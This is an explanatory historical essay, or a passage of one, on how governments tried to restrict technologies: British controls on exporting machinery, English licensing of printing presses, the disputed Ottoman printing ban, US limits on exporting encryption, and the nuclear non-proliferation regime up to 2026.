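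The depression that began in 1837 cut orders at home and gave machine makers another reason to look for customers overseas. A parliamentary committee heard evidence from both sides in 1841 and recommended repeal. Parliament lifted the ban on machinery exports in August 1843.

The restriction on artisans leaving probably caused more delay than the ban on exporting machines. Grace's Guide notes that foreigners who bought a machine or learned its design often made little progress without experienced engineers. Once engineers could leave freely in 1824, the machine ban protected mill owners much less, and for its last nineteen years it mainly cost British machine makers sales.

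### How the three monopolies failed

Emigration and recruitment both took skills abroad, but governments had a better chance of stopping recruitment. Venice knew which workers had gone to Paris and could bargain for their return. Slater left on his own initiative, and the authorities had no reason to look for him. He also threatened the monopoly because he understood most of the process. Similarly, a single metallurgist later took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Keeping such people at home can delay the spread of a craft that takes years to learn, but it does little to stop people from copying a text or software.

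Dividing the knowledge, as the Byzantines are thought to have done, makes any one emigrant less useful to a rival, but it also makes the owners more likely to lose the knowledge themselves. Murano had too many trained glassmakers to forget how to make mirrors, and Britain had thousands of mechanics. If only a few people in Constantinople could make Greek fire, one palace coup might have ended production.

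Restrictions on workers could not prevent independent invention. French glassmakers might never have matched the quality of Venetian mirrors by imitating them, but they developed a better method, casting. In England, George Ravenscroft patented a new clear glass in 1674 and later made it with lead, which gave English makers an alternative to Venetian *cristallo*.

Domestic interests changed only in Britain, where the government had to choose between two large industries, one of which wanted foreign customers. The Byzantine emperors controlled the manufacture of Greek fire and had no such industry to satisfy. But Emperor Constantine VII warned his son about an official who had taken a bribe to give some of it to the empire's enemies.

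All three monopolies lasted longer than the "half a decade" that von Neumann allowed for military secrets, but he was writing about twentieth-century science, which advanced much faster. A recipe for Greek fire was probably still useful a century later. Textile machinery changed more quickly. By the time Slater had Arkwright's machines working in Pawtucket, many Lancashire spinners were switching to the mule, a newer machine that made finer thread.

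## What happened when the restricted thing was easy to copy?

Samuel Slater spent years in a Derbyshire mill before he could rebuild Arkwright's machines. Anyone with a printing press could copy a forbidden pamphlet much more easily, and by the 1990s a computer user could copy a forbidden program in minutes. Governments could try to control either the copying equipment or the copies. English governments limited the number of presses from 1586 to 1695, with interruptions. Until 2000 the United States kept many commercial products from using strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The Ottoman sultans probably never banned printing, although many books claim they did for over two centuries.

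### What the Crown and the guild each gained

The Stationers' Company was the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. In 1557 Queen Mary gave it a charter under which only its members and people with a royal licence could print for sale in England. In the preamble she complained of "seditious and heretical books", so many historians have seen the charter as a bargain that gave the Crown a censor and the guild a monopoly.

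*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) explains why others doubt this. The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542. Elizabeth, a Protestant, confirmed it in 1559 without removing its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Few printers sought official approval. Of about 1,600 entries in the guild's register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty record an official licence.

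The sceptics are probably right that the guild's main gain in 1557 was commercial. A member who registered a title got the sole right to print it, and the guild could search workshops to protect its trade. The Crown gained the help of people who knew the trade and had their own reasons to look for illegal printing.

Royal patents had reserved the most profitable books, including the standard Latin grammar, for a handful of stationers. In the 1580s, poorer printers led by John Wolfe pirated these books and argued that anyone had the right to print any lawful book. Wolfe went to prison, then gave in and received a share of one of the patents. The patent holders told the Privy Council that heresy and treason would spread unless "onlie knowne men" could print.

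In a 1586 decree, the Star Chamber, a royal court, gave the printers' guild most of what it wanted. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), owners had to register every press with the guild, and no one could set up a press outside London except in Oxford and Cambridge. The guild's wardens could seize an illegal press and have it sawn up or battered at a smith's forge. The court would also punish people who broke the guild's own rules, so the state was now enforcing a private monopoly.

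### Twenty printers and four typefounders

A second decree, in 1637, limited the number of printers and presses. Its text, reproduced in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, names twenty master printers in addition to those of the king and the universities. Each of the twenty could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the guild, so together they could keep at most sixty. Each also had to give a £300 bond against unlicensed printing.

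The decree also regulated the suppliers of printing equipment. It allowed only four founders to cast type, and a carpenter or smith had to tell the guild before making a press or its ironwork. Type was probably easier to control than presses, since many carpenters could build a wooden press but few people could cast thousands of matching letters. Officials also blamed unemployed journeymen for much of the "secret Printing in corners", so the decree required master printers to hire them.

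These rules did not reach foreign presses. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) cites an estimate that an average of 31 books a year came from the Continent in the five years before 1621, rising to 59 in 1621 as the English followed news of a European war. The 1637 decree let importers land books only in London and open the packages only with a clergyman and a guild officer present.

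Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641, and controls on printing collapsed. Journeymen opened their own shops, and printers pirated one another's books. Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008) recounts that the stationers' guild asked Parliament to restore order and compared its members to cattle in an overstocked field. Parliament, itself troubled by hostile pamphlets, brought back licensing in June 1643. It admitted that people had set up so many private presses that "no industry could be sufficient" to catch all the offenders. Craftsmen could build more presses as soon as the court was gone, so presses had been scarce mainly because the court punished unlicensed owners.

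### Why Parliament let the law lapse

After the restoration of the monarchy, Parliament returned to the scheme of 1637. The Licensing Act of 1662 (*An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, British History Online) declares that there is "no surer meanes" of preventing sedition than to limit the number of presses. It again limited the number of master printers to twenty, but existing printers could stay in business until deaths and departures brought the number down. The universities kept their privileges, the city of York could have a press, and one stationer, John Streater, was exempt from the Act.

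Roger L'Estrange, the official who supervised the press for most of this period, thought the guild policed it poorly. He complained that printers and booksellers, who were supposed to support regulation, were undermining it. The arrangement had this weakness from the beginning. The guild had a strong interest in suppressing pirated copies of its own titles, but its members could profit from a seditious pamphlet that sold well.

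The Act lapsed in 1679, but Parliament revived it in 1685 and renewed it in 1693. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it again and gave eighteen reasons, which British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* prints in full. The Commons complained that the Act had "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". The Act set no particular penalty for seditious printing, which the ordinary courts could already punish, but imposed heavy penalties in matters that concerned neither Church nor state.

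Some of their objections were about verification. A smith had to report ironwork for a press, but he might not know what a customer wanted the iron for. A customs officer could not open a packet of books until a guild member and a scholar arrived, but he could not tell that it contained books without opening it. Other objections were about the guild, which had a monopoly on most of the classical authors. Scholars had to buy its expensive and inaccurate editions because the Act kept out better foreign ones.

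The philosopher John Locke had supplied many of these arguments to his friend Edward Clarke, the member of Parliament who presented them. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) notes that Locke mentioned the liberty to print but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". The Commons also said little about free speech. The monopoly had given the guild a reason to enforce the law, but by 1695 it had also created opponents who were willing to give up censorship to end the monopoly.

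The House of Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May. Printers could then work in provincial towns such as Birmingham and Chester, according to UWM Libraries' *Expiration of the Licensing Act*. Authors and printers could still go to prison for sedition, but only after publication. The guild lobbied for new protection, and in 1710 Parliament passed the first copyright statute. It protected copyright owners against unauthorised copies of particular books but did not limit how many people could own a press.

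### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the usual story, in which Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, began as a European rumour. According to Blair (2023), a historian who taught her, Schwartz looked for evidence of four decrees that writers had cited as bans. She could show that only two existed, and neither was a ban.

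In 1588, Murad III issued a decree protecting two Italian merchants, the Bandini brothers, who were importing books printed in Arabic, Ottoman Turkish and Persian (Leber 2025, *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*). A 1727 decree gave İbrahim Müteferrika permission to print in Istanbul.

Schwartz traced the rumour of an Ottoman ban on printing to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. A century later Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, wrote that the Turks did not print books, but that nobody prohibited it. The rumour suited Europeans who thought the Ottomans backward, and nineteenth-century Ottoman historians also used it to argue that a modern state had to limit the influence of religion.

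Religious minorities in the empire had long been printing. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, dates the first Hebrew press to the second half of the fifteenth century, and Armenian, Greek and Arab Christian presses followed. Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* mentions that Jesuits got a Greek press closed, but this was a quarrel between Christians and is little evidence of the sultans' attitude to printing.

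There may still have been a narrower restriction. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, passes on the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early report refers to a rule against non-Muslims printing in the language of the ruling Muslims. If this rule existed, it did not cover all printing in Arabic script, because a Christian press in Aleppo was producing Arabic religious books by 1706.

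Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, still think the sultans' attitude matters. They point out that the Ottomans adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish. In their view, rulers held back because printing could weaken the religious authorities who gave their rule legitimacy.

This argument would be stronger if demand for printed books had been large once printing was permitted. Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, ran a private printing business with strong official support. He and his partner hired Jewish and Armenian craftsmen and published dictionaries, histories and works of geography. But Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that Müteferrika's surroundings were not ready for him, and that printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest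 only in the nineteenth century.

Müteferrika printed no Islamic religious books, and historians disagree about whether the government forbade them or he never intended to print any. If the government did forbid them, it may have closed off his largest market, which would make the slow start weaker evidence of low demand. But a limit on what one permitted press could print is much narrower than a ban on printing, so the Ottoman case should not count as an example of a society successfully giving up a technology.

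### Strong encryption as a weapon

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken more than 5,000 years.

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, largely controlled advanced cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then the government published an encryption standard with a 56-bit key, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography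 Policy*, Whitfield Diffie and Landau write that the NSA hoped for legal limits on research and publication. The committee that studied the question recommended only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. Diffie and Landau were hardly neutral, since Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems. But they acknowledge that the government had more success restricting exports.

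American law classed encryption as a munition, and exporters needed individual licences. These export controls also weakened security inside the United States, where no law restricted the use of encryption. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of every product was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everybody.

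In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Even encryption this weak would have hampered mass surveillance if enough people had used it, because an agency that has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording can't take a month to break it. The next year the government proposed Clipper, a telephone encryption system that came with spare keys for federal agencies to hold, but it sold poorly.

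Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already released strong encryption to the public without a licence. His free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) came out in 1991 and used keys of at least 128 bits, according to Simple Programmer's *History of the Internet*. It spread abroad over the internet, and convicting Zimmermann could not have recalled the copies. Customs officials investigated him for exporting a munition, but the government never prosecuted him, as Computerwoche reports.

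The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish the code of an encryption program on the internet, which the government treated as an export because foreigners could read it there. He argued that requiring a licence violated his freedom of speech. The government's position was awkward because it did not claim the same power over code printed on paper, which a foreign reader could type into a computer. Bernstein won in a district court and again on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then changed its regulations and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The litigation put pressure on officials but never produced a final ruling against the controls.

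### Why the export rules changed

The rules stayed in place for nine years after PGP appeared, so copying alone can't explain why the government gave them up. Commercial demand grew enormously in those years because companies needed encryption to sell things over the internet. A system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer was also good enough to protect a military secret, so officials could no longer separate civilian products from military ones by the strength of their encryption.

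Foreign companies could meet this demand if American ones could not. In 1950 an export ban cost American firms little because they had few foreign customers for such goods. By the late 1990s, companies in Europe and Israel were selling strong encryption, and an American firm that obeyed the rules lost sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Manchester's machine makers had made much the same complaint in 1841.

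The government loosened its controls in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict controls. That year a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, advised the government to let companies export 56-bit encryption easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes further relaxations in 1998.

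The administration also tried to bring foreign suppliers under similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only if it used keys of up to 64 bits. Then Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network that many of them suspected of commercial spying. This gave them a reason to want strong encryption for themselves, and cooperation broke down.

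By 1999 a bill to loosen the export controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The White House announced that it would change the rules itself, and from January 2000 companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but found little support and dropped the idea within weeks.

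### Controlling equipment and controlling copies

English officials could count presses, license typefounders and break up illegal equipment. Breaking a press ended its output, while burning a pamphlet left other copies in circulation. These controls limited the number of lawful printers reasonably well when courts enforced them, but they had less effect on what people read because Dutch printers could supply English readers.

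Encryption ran on ordinary computers, so the American government had no special equipment to license and controlled companies instead. That worked on large firms, which had products to sell and licences to lose, but it failed with Zimmermann, who was giving his program away. Later, programmers around the world collaborated on software whose code anyone could read and alter, so a foreign programmer could add any encryption that Americans left out.

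Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in force. Few civilians wanted cryptography for much of that time, so the controls were only part of the reason. But in the 1990s they slowed the spread of a technology that people could already copy. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get the program PGP, but most people used whatever came with their computer, and the government could still influence what manufacturers included.

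The January 2000 rules kept some controls on sales where officials could still identify the customer. A company could freely export an operating system with strong encryption to millions of buyers, but it needed permission to sell a custom-built telephone switch to a foreign government.

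## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. More than 180 others have none, though many could afford a weapons programme. One reason is that a nuclear weapon, unlike encryption software that runs on any computer, needs material that only large, specialised plants can make, so governments can track and guard that material. This can't be the whole explanation, because Japan has far more money and engineers than North Korea but no nuclear weapons.

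### The American monopoly

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, although British and Canadian scientists had helped to develop them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Information about bombs and their materials was secret as soon as anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed on such secrets to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The rules also shut out allies, and within months Britain began its own bomb programme, which tested a weapon in 1952.

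The Americans also offered to end their monopoly under certain conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all the dangerous work, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. States could do harmless work, such as medical research, under licence. This would have simplified verification, because any government-run plutonium plant would have been a breach. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

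The two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union countered with a proposal to destroy the bombs first and arrange the controls afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

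The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. He probably saved the Soviet programme only a year or two, because it had able physicists who already knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American wartime project, had hoped to slow other countries by securing the world's rich uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in eastern Europe and central Asia. Von Neumann's 1955 estimate that military secrets last half a decade fits the atomic bomb well, and he may have had this case in mind.

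Secrecy became less useful to the United States once the Soviet Union had the bomb. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let licensed American companies run reactors and let the government help friendly countries that promised not to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, was responsible for promoting nuclear power and checking that nobody diverted it to military use.

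American policy on the weapons themselves was less consistent. In a review of recent research on the spread of nuclear weapons, published in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti recalls that Washington tried in the 1950s to stop its European allies from building their own separation plant. Yet later in the decade it began sharing nuclear weapons within NATO, its alliance with Western Europe and Canada. Members of a congressional committee who inspected the European bases in 1960 found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

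### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines a weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the category to the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may develop nuclear power and can expect help with it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

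The treaty places few restrictions on the five licensed holders. It doesn't limit how many weapons they may keep, require inspections of their arsenals or set a date for disarmament. It was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The other states gave up their best opportunity to bargain, since they could have offered another fixed term and made the next extension depend on disarmament.

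States without nuclear weapons still had a good reason to agree, because each benefits when its neighbours don't have them either, even if the five never disarm. For example, Argentina is safer if Brazil has no bomb, regardless of how many the United States keeps. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

| State | First nuclear test | Position under the treaty |
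|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised weapon state |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Recognised weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised weapon state; joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised weapon state; joined in 1992 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
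| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |

### Counting uranium and plutonium

Getting fissile material is the main obstacle for anyone who wants a bomb. Only about seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the lighter kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by passing uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. These are cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier atoms gather near the wall. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent.

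A state that lawfully makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 993 are the heavier kind and 7 are uranium-235. To raise the share of uranium-235 to 4.5 per cent, a level used in power-station fuel, a plant has to remove about 844 of the heavier atoms. To reach 60 per cent it has to remove 988, and to reach 90 per cent, 992. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, so they must start with more natural uranium, but the pattern is the same.

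Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. To get it out, engineers must dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant. A country can run reactors for decades without building such a plant.

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, start with bookkeeping. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find. If a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 60 kg, it should have 90 kg. If inspectors find 88 kg, either 2 kg is missing or a measurement is wrong. The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to make a bomb from 8 kg of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

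If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved material between visits.

These methods work only on material that inspectors know about. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, but members can refuse to sign it.

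### Why Kennedy's forecast was wrong

In March 1963 President Kennedy (*The President's News Conference*, 1963) told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By the end of 1975 six states had tested a nuclear weapon, and Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. No other state has acquired them since North Korea, the ninth, held its first test in 2006.

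Kennedy was defending slow negotiations on a nuclear test ban, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. His forecast described what might happen if such efforts failed. He may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, so the difference between his forecast and the outcome doesn't measure what the NPT achieved.

Some governments saw little use for nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2016) begin *Nuclear Politics* with a remark by Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." But his navy was secretly working on uranium enrichment at the time, officially for submarine engines. Brazil never built a bomb, and in 1991 it agreed with Argentina that each would inspect the other's nuclear material. A government with no dangerous enemy may still want the ability to make a weapon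 in case an enemy appears.

Cost can delay a nuclear weapons programme, but it doesn't explain which states ended up with weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden could have afforded them but never built any.

Alliances explain why several rich countries never built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, which they might have lost by building their own bombs. South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The historian Hal Brands, reviewing work by Francis Gavin in the Maddux and Macdonald collection, wonders how much of this restraint came from the American promise of protection and how much from the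 American troops stationed in these countries. Alliances don't always have this effect, since Britain and France were also American allies and still built bombs.

Coercion has a mixed record. The United States pressed Pakistan for years to stop its programme, but needed Pakistani help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said Washington still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". Once programmes had succeeded, American officials pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test or reveal their weapons, according to Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose research Brands also reviews. Brands thinks this pressure may have helped to keep South Africa's weapons hidden until its government scrapped them.

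Coercion may work better when the accused government can save face. Enrichment has peaceful uses, which makes cheating easier to hide. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that these uses also let a government caught seeking weapons stop while denying that it ever broke the rules, so it loses less support for backing down.

Norms are the hardest explanation to test, because a state that abstains on principle behaves just like one that has no use for a bomb. The best evidence that norms matter is that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that sought weapons, such as Iraq and Libya, hid their programs and denied having them. These states may have feared punishment more than disapproval, but a widely accepted rule also helps other governments agree on a punishment.

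### Collusion between the superpowers

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty needed both willing members and coercion by the superpowers. Their account combines two older explanations, that the treaty is a grand bargain most states join willingly and that it is a cartel in which the superpowers force everyone else to go without nuclear weapons. A few states want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, but they can sustain this only if nearly everyone else complies willingly.

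Suppose, for illustration, that restraining one determined state costs 10 units a year and the superpowers will spend 50 between them, so they can restrain five. If four states are determined to have the bomb, the treaty holds. If 30 are, at least 25 will get it, and then their neighbours have a reason to want it too. So a small increase in the number of determined states could overwhelm a system that had seemed secure.

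The superpowers also had to act together. If the United States alone had punished an ally for seeking the bomb, the Soviet Union could have won that ally over by offering it protection. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, both governments pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place.

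Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' cooperation to trouble with allies that had newly acquired nuclear weapons. France defied the United States, and China broke with the Soviet Union. The two tested their theory using data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or comply with it. The results supported the theory, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect earlier studies had doubted.

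Nuti disputes the motive. In his view, the Soviet Union was worried mainly about West Germany, and American policy changed because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States. After that, Washington could no longer risk letting other governments share control of its weapons. He adds that both superpowers put their struggle against each other ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons when the two goals conflicted. The case of Pakistan in the 1980s supports this last point.

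The superpowers may have begun to cooperate for Nuti's reasons, but their cooperation could still have had the effect that Coe and Vaynman describe. Unlike the other theories, Coe and Vaynman's also explains how enforcement could be so patchy and still work for most of the world. Its weakness is that it describes a world with two superpowers. The political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether China will want to cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is already eroding the system.

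### How centrifuge designs reached Pakistan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. It was licensed for civilian work, and West Germany and the Netherlands had renounced the bomb. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a contractor for the Dutch side of the project. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German documents about the newest centrifuges, although he had only a limited security clearance.

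India tested its first nuclear device that May, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister a few months later. Dutch officials became suspicious of Khan and moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not come back. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so it could watch him.

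Khan took centrifuge designs with him and knew which companies supplied Urenco, whereas Samuel Slater had rebuilt Arkwright's machines largely from memory. The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the drawings, because Pakistan couldn't yet make the special steel, bearings and electronics that centrifuges need. European firms sold Pakistan many of these parts, often legally, because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than components. Britain had left a similar gap in its ban on exporting spinning machines by licensing exports of machine tools.

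Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan left the Netherlands, and it tested several in 1998. By then Khan was selling the technology himself. Iran, Libya and North Korea received centrifuge designs or parts from his network, which collapsed after officials intercepted a shipment of parts to Libya in October 2003. Leaks from one company had therefore helped four countries, and the first centrifuges Iran installed were derived from a Urenco design.

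### The holdouts and the one departure

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. But India broke an assurance of peaceful use to its suppliers when it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and under what conditions.

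In 2008, at American request, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules, which let India buy civilian reactors and fuel. American officials argued that inspectors would gain access to more of India's civilian plants. But India got much of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers to states that give up nuclear weapons, while keeping its own. Treaty members such as Brazil and South Africa could reasonably ask what they had gained by joining.

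North Korea is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have announced that it was leaving and gone through with it. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 but broke down in 2002, when Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more.

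Safeguards had worked, in the sense that inspectors caught the discrepancy more than a decade before the first test, but the other governments could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and an attack would have risked retaliation against Seoul, which was within range of thousands of North Korean guns.

### States that gave the weapons up

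South Africa secretly built six uranium bombs and dismantled them at the start of the 1990s. It then joined the treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk only revealed the bombs' existence in 1993. Inspectors reviewed the production records and found the country's account of its uranium broadly consistent.

South Africa is the only state that has given up nuclear weapons it had built and controlled, and it did so in unusually favourable circumstances. The Cuban troops it had fought in Angola were going home, the Cold War was ending, and white leaders expected to hand power to the black majority. Some of those leaders probably didn't want the next government to inherit the weapons.

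Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, then the third-largest arsenal, but could not readily use them because Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have bypassed the codes, but at great expense and with both Russia and the United States opposed. By the end of 1996 all three countries had sent their warheads to Russia.

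Ukraine received money and reactor fuel for giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Historians can't tell whether a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented this, or whether Russia would have attacked in the 1990s to stop Ukraine from acquiring one. But a government asked to disarm in return for a written promise now has a strong reason to refuse.

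### War, inspections and arsenals in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not reply to Russia before the treaty ended.

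SIPRI estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The total has fallen for decades, but SIPRI expects it to start rising because states are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026) calculate in *World nuclear forces* that this was roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to its arsenal faster than any other country.

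Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent without leaving the treaty. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in a 12-day war. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, but Iran has not said what happened to its enriched uranium, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Israel and the United States began another war against Iran on 28 February 2026. That war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

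The missing uranium matters more than the buildings. The IAEA's last figure was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so Iran has enough for ten if it enriches the stock further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but it has made none since the bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). In June 2025, Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is.

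The bombing therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium but left inspectors knowing less about the uranium it already had. Iran argues that it can't safely admit inspectors while the American president threatens further attacks on the same sites. It also worries that what the agency learns might leak, especially since Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. These objections are partly an excuse, because Iran was obstructing the agency's investigation of old undeclared sites before the war. But any government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide the location of its nuclear material.

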